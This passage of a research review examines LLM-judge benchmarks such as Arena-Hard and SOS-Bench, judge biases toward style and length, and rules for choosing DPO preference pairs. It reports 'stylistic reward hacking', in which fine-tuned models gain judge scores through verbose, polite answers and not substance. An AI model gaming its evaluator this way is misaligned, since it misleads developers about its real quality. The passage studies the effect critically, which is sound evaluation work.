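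To see what such results miss, Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench (short for "Substance Outweighs Style") from existing tests with known answers. It has 152,380 questions and gives separate average scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. Over half of the 22,550 world knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the rest include mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. Instruction following has only 740 questions. Safety has 129,090, nearly half of them from BBQ, a test for social stereotypes. With these question counts, the margin of error is about 3.6 points for instruction following, 0.5 for world knowledge and 0.3 for safety.

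### Five criteria and one verdict

Feuer and colleagues first examined what judges reward on Arena-Hard. They rewrote the benchmark's judge prompt so that the judge compared each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They also instructed the judge not to mix the criteria or favour longer answers. They tested several fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, the base model, the older and much smaller OPT-125M, and several GPT models.

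Each model received an overall score and a score on each criterion. The correlations between the two, averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), were:

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that LLM judges weight the criteria in their own way, favouring style and completeness. They think this explains why a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model ranked above GPT-4. Its answers were verbose, didactic and blandly polite, a pattern they call "stylistic reward hacking".

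A halo effect would also produce these correlations. A rater who forms a general impression of an answer may mark every criterion to match it, and here one judge wrote all six verdicts in a single reply. The style mark could then follow from the overall verdict instead of causing it. The paper's appendices contain some evidence for this. The prompt defined good style as avoiding "unnecessary or long lists, generic introductions, and pat summaries", but the published sample answer from the top-ranked model opens with "What a fantastic idea!" and consists mostly of headings and lists. If answers like this earned high marks for style, the judges were not applying the definition.

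A factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o supports the same conclusion. Correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one common factor, which Feuer and colleagues named "quality". The published loadings imply that, within single comparisons, scores for style correlated at about 0.81 with those for correctness and about 0.90 with those for completeness. Because GPT-4o barely distinguished the three, the near-perfect correlation for style is weak evidence that style influenced its judgments more than correctness did. Some of the overlap may also reflect real differences in the quality of the responses, since OPT-125M is worse than GPT-4 at nearly everything.

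Later work tested the halo objection by having judges score one criterion at a time. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study on Arena-Hard, did this for correctness, conciseness and style. The scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo in the grading of student essays as the correlation between criteria that remains after a statistical model accounts for essay quality and judge severity. Using a separate call for each criterion cut median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 across six inexpensive judges. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained human raters, but considers the question open. To reduce halo, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments as its main method.

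Scoring each criterion separately therefore reduces the halo effect but does not remove it. The stable rankings suggest that giving all the scores in one reply did not cause the whole pattern, though a judge asked only about style may still give higher marks to the answer it finds better overall.

### Sarcasm, brevity and errors

Changing the answers gives more direct evidence than correlating scores. Feuer and colleagues took the top-ranked model's answers, made one type of change at a time to all of them, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. GPT-4o-mini also rewrote the answers, except for the factual errors, which the researchers added by hand.

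| Change to every answer | Share of the original score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The changes differ greatly in size. Sarcasm runs through the whole answer, while the factual error affects one statement. In the published example, a page-long plan for a chatbot now recommends not normalising data, "to facilitate easy querying". Many readers would miss this or take it for a typing mistake. To make answers concise, GPT-4o-mini was told to cut helpful tips and remove all comments from code, so those answers lost content as well as words. Bharadwaj and colleagues' paired rewrites are better at isolating a single feature, and they include human judgments. Nobody asked people to judge the altered answers in SOS-Bench, and many people would probably also choose a polite answer with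 one mistake over a jeering answer with none.

Even so, a loss of 13% is small when every answer contains an error that the researchers considered important. A judge this lenient would let many wrong answers into a training set if they were complete and pleasantly written. The judge did penalize some decoration, however. Adding lists of references to a model's answers lowered the score by 48 to 49%, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary.

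### What DPO added

In the experiment that matters most for preference data, Feuer and colleagues compared three fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B before and after DPO on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4 Preview, Arena-Hard's usual judge, scored the answers.

| Fine-tuning data (examples) | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mix (330,000) | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
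| Magpie (450,000) | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat (200,000) | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judged scores rose by 8.1, 22.8 and 4.6 points, while world knowledge scores fell by 1.0, 1.8 and 1.8. The changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error. Safety improved clearly for the Magpie model, by 5.0 points, and by less than a point for the others.

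The Tülu and Magpie gains on Arena-Hard differ widely in points but are almost identical in log-odds, at 1.15 and 1.14. The UltraChat gain is uncertain because an appendix gives that model's starting score as 4.4 instead of 9.2, which would make the gain 9.4 points, or 1.26 in log-odds. The safety results also conflict, with the score after DPO falling to 46.8 in the appendix but rising to 48.5 in the main table.

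Versions of GPT-4 both labelled the UltraFeedback pairs and judged the resulting models, so a shared bias could have inflated the gains. The experiment does not show by how much, because Feuer and colleagues give no length-controlled scores for these models and no verdicts from an unrelated judge. A model can also become much more useful in conversation while getting slightly worse at exam questions. The experiment does show that a higher Arena-Hard score is not evidence that a model knows more. It compares DPO with no DPO, using the same preference data for all three models, so it cannot show whether one way of choosing pairs is better than another.

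The loss of knowledge is small and needs careful interpretation, because the margins of error account for the choice of questions but not for variation in training. Feuer and colleagues' own UltraChat model and another laboratory's version differed by 4.4 points on LiveBench, a regularly updated test of about 1,000 questions. But all three models in the table lost knowledge, and the UltraChat model also lost 1.1 to 1.9 points under three other preference-training methods. Another method, ORPO, raised world knowledge by 0.4 points, but safety fell by 4.8.

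Other experiments confirm that the loss is common but avoidable. *FocalPO* (2025) reports that scores on MMLU and GSM8K fell after DPO, even though the average over six tests rose. The method in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) improved judged results and left the average on six academic tests slightly above the base model's.

### Dataset size and curation

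Feuer and colleagues also compared models after SFT alone. The size of the fine-tuning dataset predicted world knowledge, instruction following and safety better than the curation method did. Arena-Hard was the only measure that did not follow this pattern. The trends were similar but weaker when they used Mistral-7B as the base model.

Two of the starting models in the DPO experiment show how much the judged score can differ from scores on tests with known answers. One was trained on Magpie, a dataset generated by prompting an already fine-tuned model without giving it a question, and the other on Tülu. The Magpie model scored 1.9 points lower than the Tülu model on world knowledge, 7.2 lower on instruction following and 6.7 lower on safety, but its Arena-Hard score was four times as high. A developer choosing between the two datasets by Arena-Hard alone would have picked Magpie.

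Magpie is also the larger dataset, so size does not reliably predict which of two datasets will produce the better model. Public datasets differ in prompt variety and answer quality as well as size, and a trend across them cannot separate the effects of the three. A model trained on Replete Coder, a specialist collection of 2.8 million examples, scored 5.3% on coding, while one trained on Bagel, a general collection of 4 million, scored 18.6%. Feuer and colleagues therefore name prompt diversity as the other main influence.

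These results are consistent with the gains that some selection rules achieved over random subsets. Those experiments compared equal-sized subsets of the same pool, while Feuer and colleagues compared whole datasets from different sources. Their result is better evidence against the idea that a thousand well-chosen examples can replace a large and varied collection.

### Averages over models and single verdicts

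A correlation across a dozen models is weak evidence of how a judge decides a single comparison. In the follow-up, Feuer and colleagues measured how much of the variation in individual verdicts the same five criteria could explain. The criteria left 26% of it unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52 to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71 to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. After Arena-Hard had combined the verdicts into a score for each model, almost no variation remained unexplained. DeepSeek-R1-32B's figures are high partly because it often failed to give a usable verdict, and the researchers counted each failure as no preference.

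Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts several times with identical instructions. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, while the verdicts on 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a loss and a tie. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out. *Behind Aggregate Scores*, the paper reporting these results, argues that aggregation creates an illusion of stability, but averaging hundreds of noisy verdicts is also a legitimate way to get a precise score.

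In the model $J = Q + bL + e$, averaging verdicts removes the noise $e$ but not the judge's taste $bL$, so a benchmark score can be precise but still biased. A preference label usually rests on a single verdict, so training data contains both the noise and the bias.

Yorke also told the judge to put factual and technical accuracy before helpfulness. The score changed by half a point, with an error of about 1.4. The outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts, 6.7 percentage points more than reruns alone would produce. GPT-4.1 may already have given accuracy a high weight on these prompts, which are all coding and mathematics, or the new instruction may have had little influence on it.

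### Which tests agree with people

Feuer and colleagues' own comparison of eight leading models provides the strongest defence of Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard's scores correlated at 0.81 with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.40 with HELM, Stanford's collection of tests with known answers. HELM and LiveBench correlated with each other at 0.94. If a judged benchmark is meant to predict what people prefer, Arena-Hard did so, and its disagreement with tests that have known answers does not prove that it failed.

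The human votes correlated with HELM at 0.68. The judge may therefore have agreed less with tests of correctness than voters did, but eight models are too few to establish this. The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9.

*RSI Arena* (2026) found much the same pattern among ten newer models. Human ratings correlated at 0.95 with WildBench and 0.85 with Arena-Hard, both of which use LLM judges. The correlation with checkable tests depended heavily on the type of test. It was 0.77 for GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, but only 0.10 and −0.30 for two mathematics competitions. Human ratings also correlated at 0.78 with the median length of a model's answers, about as strongly as with GPQA.

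Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, report much closer agreement. They compared 160 standard benchmark scores with the preferences of over 2,000 annotators and found that most correlated strongly, although human ratings of safety correlated negatively with the benchmarks. They tested only four models, the Llama 2 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Almost any ability improves with size, so strong correlations are likely across that range. The results therefore provide little evidence about the same-sized models that curation studies compare.

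A benchmark can also predict human votes without having a judge read a model's answers. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) tested how well each model, acting as a judge, agreed with existing preference labels. Combining this measure with IFEval gave a rank correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena across 23 models. The labels still reflect the tastes of whoever supplied them.

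Feuer and colleagues ran their judge experiments only on Arena-Hard, and they warn against assuming that every judged benchmark has the same biases. Replacing Arena-Hard's questions with ones from non-technical forums barely changed the ranking of models, while changing the baseline model or the judge's instructions had a larger effect. In *Style over Substance*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues found that two newer judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, agreed with human judgments of group conversations only slightly more often than chance.

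Arena-Hard has changed since 2024. According to Yorke, its official setup now uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge and controls for style. Style-controlled scores depend on which other models are included in the calculation. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.0 on the official leaderboard but 50.1 in a local rerun of the published script, which used existing judgments and no new answers. Even with style control, a small model can rank near the top. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained against an LLM judge came second on the benchmark's hard prompts, with a style-controlled score of 86.2%.

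## Choosing preference pairs by their quality gap

Feuer and colleagues' DPO experiment used a single set of preference pairs. A developer with many answers to the same prompt has to choose which two to pair. They can pair two good answers, so that the model learns fine distinctions, or pair a very good answer with a very bad one, which gives a wide quality gap. If a judge measures the gap, the pairs with the widest gaps will also tend to differ most in whatever features the judge scores highly.

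### Nine rules for picking two answers

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine such rules in the same pipeline, which processes the prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, 30 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each write an answer. A reward estimator predicts the quality of every answer, a selection rule picks two, and a judge scores those two and labels the higher-scoring one as chosen. The new pairs go into the estimator's training data before the next batch.

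The estimator consists of 20 small networks on top of a frozen Skywork reward model. The average of their outputs is the predicted reward $r$, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much the outputs vary. The plausible rewards for each answer range from $r - \beta\sigma$ to $r + \beta\sigma$, where $\beta$ is 1 or 2 and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO.

The judge is Qwen3-235B, which is also one of the 30 models that write answers. It gives a mark from 1 to 5 for each of UltraFeedback's four qualities. The pipeline averages the five possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so 60% on a 5 and 40% on a 4 gives 4.6. This avoids most of the ties that would come from using only the digit the judge writes. Letting the judge reason first lowered its agreement with UltraFeedback's existing labels from 76.7% of pairs to 73.5%, because it then nearly always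 put all the probability on a single digit.

Five of the rules matter most here:

- Random draws two of the 30 answers.
- MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and takes the best and the worst.
- DeltaQwen always takes the answer from Qwen3-32B as chosen and the one from Qwen3-0.6B as rejected, on the hypothesis that the difference between two answers teaches more than their absolute quality. It uses no judge.
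- DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) draws a random value from each answer's range of plausible rewards and takes the answer with the highest value. It then draws again and takes the answer with the lowest.
- DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest possible gap, meaning the top of one answer's range minus the bottom of another's.

The new methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, need only two judge scores per prompt, compared with MaxMin's 30, although all 30 models still have to write an answer. The judge's preferences can affect MaxMin's data directly, and they affect the data from DRTS and DeltaUCB through the estimator, which learns from the judge's earlier labels.

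Of the other four rules, one is UltraFeedback's own and three come from earlier research. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. DTS and MaxMinLCB look for the best answers, so they tend to pair two strong ones.

### The results without AlpacaEval

Melikidze and colleagues ran DPO on each of the nine datasets, starting from Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had been through SFT but no preference training. For each dataset, the table shows the improvement over that model in percentage points and the average gap between chosen and rejected answers on the judge's five-point scale. The last column is recalculated from the published figures.

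| Rule | Gap | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of four | Mean without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.9 | 3.7 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| MaxMin | 3.3 | 2.2 | −1.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.6 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| InfoMax | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
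| DTS | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| DRTS | 2.8 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 12.0 | 6.7 |
| UltraFeedback's original pairs | – | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

DRTS leads Random by 8.1 points on the mean of all four benchmarks, and by 4.7 points without AlpacaEval 2. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 57% of the 8.1-point lead.

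Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that the AlpacaEval changes are an order of magnitude larger than the others, so the mean hides trends in the rest of the suite. They plot their results both with and without AlpacaEval. In the main text, they apply this argument mostly to DeltaQwen, attributing its lead over DRTS to AlpacaEval, but it applies equally to DRTS's lead over Random.

They do not state whether the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled or which judge produced them. They cite the paper that introduced the length-controlled win rate, but people also often cite that paper for the benchmark as a whole. The list of contributions mentions work on different judges for AlpacaEval 2, so the judge may not have been the standard one. They also do not report the length of the models' answers or of the training pairs. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the 25.9 points would remain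 after controlling for length.

MaxMin is the clearest case of a gain that shows up on only some tests. It raised the AlpacaEval score by 28.9 points but did worse than Random on GSM8K and IFEval, the two tests where a program can check the answer. The GSM8K difference of 0.2 points is negligible, but the IFEval difference is 4.4 points. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other collections of prompts, and the IFEval loss did not appear in all of them. Averaged over the four collections, which partly overlap, MaxMin was 0.4 points behind Random on GSM8K, 0.8 behind on IFEval and 23 ahead on AlpacaEval. Overall, giving the judge full control over selection made the model no better at checkable tasks than drawing pairs at random.

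DRTS did better. Over the same four collections, it beat Random by about two points on GSM8K and one on IFEval. These gains are modest next to its average lead of 16 points on AlpacaEval.

### How firm the lead is

The figures for DRTS in the table are somewhat flattering. When Melikidze and colleagues ran the method with five random seeds, the mean improvement on IFEval was 2.5 points, half the figure in the table and slightly below Random's 2.8. The five-seed mean over all four benchmarks was 11.4 instead of 12.7, and for DeltaUCB it was 10.1 instead of 12.0. With the five-seed figures, DRTS's lead over Random without AlpacaEval falls from 4.7 to 3.5 points. (Random has only the one run, so its own figure could be off by a similar amount.)

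The likely reason is tuning. For each rule that uses the reward estimator, the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings and kept the one that did best after DPO. The standard deviation between runs was 0.6 points, so even if all 12 were equally good, the best would score about a point above the average by luck. Random and MaxMin have no estimator to tune, so they did not get this advantage.

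Most of the remaining lead comes from TruthfulQA, and there is some reason to distrust that gain. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on a very similar starting model, also a Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on Tülu data, with the same TruthfulQA score of 46.8%. Training it on a dataset of only programming examples raised TruthfulQA by 9.3 points, but lowered MMLU by 2.3 points and ARC, a test of school science, by 9.9. Pairs of code snippets can hardly teach a model about common misconceptions, and a Qwen model trained on the same data gained only half a point on TruthfulQA. So preference training seems able to raise this Llama model's TruthfulQA score for reasons that have little to do with what the pairs contain.

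The training method matters too. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with IPO and SimPO, two variants of DPO with different loss functions. Improvements on AlpacaEval 2, in points, were:

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.7 | 41.5 | 49.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 7.2 | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| MaxMin | 28.9 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| DRTS | 25.9 | 44.1 | 51.4 |

With DPO, DRTS leads Random by 18 points. With the other two methods it leads by 2.6 and 1.8 points, which is within the noise, since the standard deviation between seeds was 3.6 points for both. Random pairs with SimPO also beat DRTS pairs with DPO by a wide margin. I think these results mean that DPO, with these settings, changed the model only a little when the two answers were similar and more when the gap between them was wide, while IPO and SimPO changed it a lot whichever pairs were used. If so, much of the AlpacaEval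 lead comes from how much training changed the model, and a developer could have had it without selecting pairs.

The checkable tests support the new rule somewhat better. Without AlpacaEval, DRTS still scores 3.7 points higher than Random with IPO and 1.3 points higher with SimPO. Random selection with IPO lowered the IFEval score by 9.9 points, while DRTS raised it by 3.0. Choosing pairs with a clear gap may therefore help a model keep its ability to follow instructions under strong training.

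### What a wide gap contains

Melikidze and colleagues explain their results by the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent answers, with chosen ones averaging about 4.9, but their rejected answers averaged 4.6 or more, so the model learned little from these pairs. DRTS evidently needs weak answers to reject. When the researchers limited it to the 15 largest models in the pool, the mean improvement dropped from 11.2 to 1.7 points, but with only the five largest and the five smallest it was 9.0.

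This is convincing, but it leaves open what the model learns from the gap. The earlier model of a judge, $J = Q + bL + e$, helps show this. With $b = 0.5$, a judge that labels two random answers produces pairs whose chosen answer is ahead by 0.75 standard deviations in quality and 0.38 in the irrelevant feature $L$. If the judge instead picks the best and worst of 30 answers, the differences grow to 2.72 and 1.36. Both are 3.6 times as large, close to the actual increase on the judge's scale, from 1.0 to 3.3.

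Widening the gap therefore strengthens both the quality signal and the style signal in the pairs, but leaves the proportion of bias unchanged. If the trained model learns quality and style equally well, the biased share of the reported gain also stays the same. If it learns style more easily, as MaxMin's results suggest, widening the gap mostly teaches it more style. However, the statistical model behind this argument treats the 30 answers as interchangeable draws, and in this pool the worst answers come largely from very small models, which differ from large ones in many ways at once.

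DeltaQwen uses no judge to select or label its pairs, yet it has the largest AlpacaEval gain with DPO, and it did well on GSM8K. A high judged score therefore doesn't require training data that reflects a judge's preferences. DeltaQwen's pairs were much less useful for training a reward model. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model prefers answers known to be better, DeltaQwen's data improved the score by 10.0 points, compared with 27.8 for random pairs. A reward model trained only on answers from these two Qwen models can probably do well in training by learning to recognise which model wrote each answer.

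A more accurate scorer doesn't necessarily produce better labels either. A Skywork reward model scored 83.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 74.4% for the Qwen judge. But when Melikidze and colleagues used the reward model's scores as labels in early experiments, the trained models got significantly worse.

### UltraFeedback's labels

All these methods start from some measure of which answer is better, and in UltraFeedback that measure is noisy. Djuhera and colleagues scored its pairs with a separate reward model, which agreed with 70 to 80% of the labels. Agreement was in the same range for three other popular datasets, one of which includes human ratings. The Qwen judge agreed with 76.7% of UltraFeedback's labels, so it and the reward model each disagree with roughly a quarter of them. Some of these labels must be wrong. In other cases the two answers are about equally good, or the reward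 model is wrong.

Training on UltraFeedback's pairs still improves scores on tests with checkable answers. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, DPO on UltraFeedback raised the average over 14 of these tests from 50.1% to 51.4% for a Llama model and from 56.6% to 58.4% for a Qwen model. MMLU scores rose slightly for both models, so the small loss of knowledge seen in SOS-Bench does not always occur. The age of the answers seems to matter less than one might expect. When Melikidze and colleagues applied UltraFeedback's rule to answers from newer models, the gain on AlpacaEval rose from 3.0 to 7.2 points, but the average gain on the other three tests fell from 4.0 to 2.5.

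### Keeping large gaps, or small ones

Other researchers take pairs that already exist and choose which to keep. They disagree about whether the gap should be large or small.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, keep the pairs with the largest gaps. Their method, BeeS, measures each gap twice. One measure is the difference between the scores of a Skywork reward model. The other is the implicit reward from DPO, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, computed with a small Llama model before and after training on 2,000 pairs. BeeS turns each difference into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right and combines them:

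$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.1 combine to only 0.5, so a pair needs support from both sources to rank highly. The argument for large gaps is that random label errors weaken what the model learns, and they are least likely to reverse a label when the true difference in quality is large.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. The paper bases this choice on the gradient of the DPO loss, which weights a pair with gap $\Delta r$ by $\sigma(-\beta\Delta r)$. This weight is one half when the gap is zero and approaches zero as the gap grows, so a model learns little from pairs that it already ranks correctly with confidence.

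*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called MixDPO. It runs DPO on the pairs with a clear gap, from the largest gap to the smallest, and then uses the remaining pairs for SFT on the chosen answer alone. Djuhera and colleagues build a collection called UltraMix from five existing ones, using a reward model together with labels for each prompt's topic and quality.

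The main results of these studies rest on quite different evidence:

| Study | Length-controlled win rate | Tests with known answers | Random subset | Longest-pairs baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | Not stated | Three, plus RewardBench 2 | Yes (random pairs) | No |
| Deng and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Qi and colleagues | Yes | RewardBench, for reward models | Yes | For reward models only |
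| Pang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Djuhera and colleagues | No LLM judge | 14 | No | No |

None of them asked people to compare the trained models.

### What length control does to each gain

Deng and colleagues report that training on the 6,000 pairs chosen by BeeS raises the win rate by around 4% compared with training on the full set of about 60,000. This matches the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate, which is higher by an average of 3.8 points over four combinations of model and dataset. The length-controlled win rate is higher by an average of 2.4 points. Compared with training on 6,000 random pairs, BeeS raises the raw win rate by 7.3 points and the length-controlled win rate by 7.4, so length does not explain its advantage over random selection.

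An experiment with repeated rounds of DPO strengthens the case. In each round the model wrote new answers, and BeeS kept a quarter of the resulting pairs. After three rounds, the Llama-3-8B base model had a controlled win rate of 32.3%, compared with 29.0% when it trained on all the pairs, and its answers were shorter (2,565 against 2,736). An instruction-tuned version showed the same pattern. A judge's preference for longer answers therefore does not explain the higher win rates, though other biases might. Each of these results comes from a single training run judged by GPT-4. Deng and colleagues did not repeat any of the runs because they considered such experiments costly and "relatively robust".

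Qi and colleagues report smaller gains. On four datasets, their selected pairs beat a random 10% by 0.9 to 1.3 points in length-controlled win rate. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so no single gain is convincing, although all four favor the selected pairs.

They are the only ones here to test keeping the longest pairs. On the Skywork dataset, a reward model trained on their selection scored 75.9% on RewardBench, compared with 73.0% for one trained on the longest 10%, 71.9% for a random 10%, and 78.1% for the full dataset. Selecting by length alone gave a little over a quarter of the method's gain over random selection, which is good evidence that the method does more than pick long answers. But they ran this baseline only for reward models, which RewardBench scores against known labels, and not for the DPO models, which are scored by an LLM judge whose bias toward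 long answers would affect the results.

MixDPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval shrinks considerably when the win rate is controlled for length. With Llama-3-8B as the model and GPT-4.1 as the judge, MixDPO's raw win rate was 36.7% against DPO's 16.8%, a lead of 19.9 points. Its length-controlled win rate was 14.4% against 9.4%, a lead of 5.0 points. In log-odds, the length-controlled lead is a bit under half the raw lead. On Arena-Hard, with the same judge, MixDPO did worse than DPO (16.6% against 20.4%). These mixed results make it hard to call MixDPO a general improvement.

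The result also depends on the threshold between large and small gaps. Pang and colleagues set it at half a point on UltraFeedback's scale, which assigned 7,387 pairs to SFT. The controlled win rate fell to 6.5% with a threshold of one point, already below plain DPO, and to 3.8% with 1.5 points. The threshold they used was the best of the three on the benchmark used for the headline result.

### A contradiction about disputed pairs

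Deng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues can't both be right in general. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, not its absolute size, so they first select the pairs with the most negative gaps, where the selecting model scores the rejected answer higher. If that happens in anything like 20 to 30% of pairs, as it did with Djuhera and colleagues' reward model, then the selected 10% consists entirely of such pairs. These would not be the "boundary cases" in the paper's argument, which assumes that gaps are positive.

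Deng and colleagues tested nearly the same selection and found it harmful. They trained a Llama 3.2 3B model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with strongly negative implicit gaps, and it won 37% of comparisons on the original AlpacaEval. A model trained on 2,000 random pairs won 83%, one trained on pairs with gaps near zero won 77%, and one trained on pairs with large positive gaps won 90%.

The selecting models may explain the difference, though neither study tests this. Deng and colleagues used a model trained on a sample of the same dataset, so if it scored a pair's rejected response much higher than the chosen one, the pair's label probably contradicted most of the others. Qi and colleagues used a finished Llama 3 model whose preference training used other data, so a pair whose rejected response it scored higher might simply reflect what was distinctive about the new dataset.

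Studies also differ in what they mean by "gap". Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between the reward model's gaps and the implicit gaps on any of their datasets, though the implicit gaps from two sizes of Llama agreed closely. A pair with a small implicit gap can therefore have a large gap in a judge's scores. The evidence from Melikidze and colleagues favours large gaps in a judge's scores but is only weak evidence about implicit gaps. The same is true of the result from Pang and colleagues, who divided UltraFeedback by gap size and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each part.

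### Selection without a judge in the evaluation

Djuhera and colleagues avoid judge bias in their evaluation by using only tests with known answers. UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the five source collections. All eight starting models scored higher when trained on UltraMix than on TuluDPO, by 1.6 points on average over 14 benchmarks.

It is less clear how much of this comes from selecting by quality. A first version kept 170,000 pairs in which the prompt was good and the reward model scored the chosen answer above both the rejected one and a threshold. It beat TuluDPO by only 0.2 points on average and did worse on two of the eight models. On the main Llama model, the whole lead came from TruthfulQA, and the average over the other 13 tests was slightly lower than with TuluDPO.

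This version was weak on programming, mathematics and following instructions, so the researchers added 20,000 pairs in those areas, some with prompts of only average quality. Most of the final gain came from that step. It was sensible, but they took it after looking at the same benchmarks they then used to report success. The result is still useful evidence about reward-based filtering, because on benchmarks not scored by an LLM judge, choosing pairs by reward model score brought very little improvement until the researchers also adjusted the mix of tasks.

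### Which way selection shifts length

Selection does not always favour longer answers. Length affects DPO mainly through the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, since anything the two have in common contributes little. Qi and colleagues' selected pairs are about 7% longer than the Skywork average, at 2,198 tokens for the chosen answer and 2,506 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is therefore 308 tokens shorter, compared with 280 in the full dataset. Any effect of these pairs on length should be to make the model's answers shorter.

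If a selection rule makes a model's answers shorter, $\Delta L$ in the statistical model is negative. A judge that favors longer answers would then underrate the trained model, and the raw win rate would understate a real improvement. Length control would raise the win rate to correct for this. A developer can find out which case applies before training by counting the tokens in the chosen and rejected answers. Qi and colleagues published those counts, but Melikidze and colleagues, whose pairs had the widest gaps, did not.

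## Olmo 3 and the removal of length bias from preference data

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, measured the lengths of the answers in its preference pairs when it built Olmo 3, a family of open models released in 2025 together with their training data. In many pairs, the chosen answer was hundreds of tokens longer than the rejected one. This was true even of pairs that no judge had labelled, in which the chosen answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. The laboratory then removed chat pairs with large differences in length, accepting lower scores on some benchmarks.

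### Learning from the difference between two answers

The idea behind the unjudged pairs comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a preference pair teaches mainly through the difference between its answers, so the chosen answer doesn't have to be very good. Suppose a model already writes answers as good as the chosen one. SFT on that answer will not help and may do harm. But if the rejected answer is worse in some consistent way, preference training can push the model from the worse answer towards the better one and then beyond it. A developer therefore needs only a reliable difference in quality, and a model's size is a cheap way to get one. (DeltaQwen, one of the rules in Melikidze and colleagues' comparison, works this way.)

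Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on a purely stylistic feature, the number of bold headings. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on answers with two or three headings, fewer than it normally wrote:

| Training | Bold headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |

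SFT moved the model towards the three headings in its examples, while DPO on pairs that differed by a single heading made it turn nearly every word into a heading. The DPO loss rewards the model for moving away from the rejected answer and doesn't set a target number of headings.

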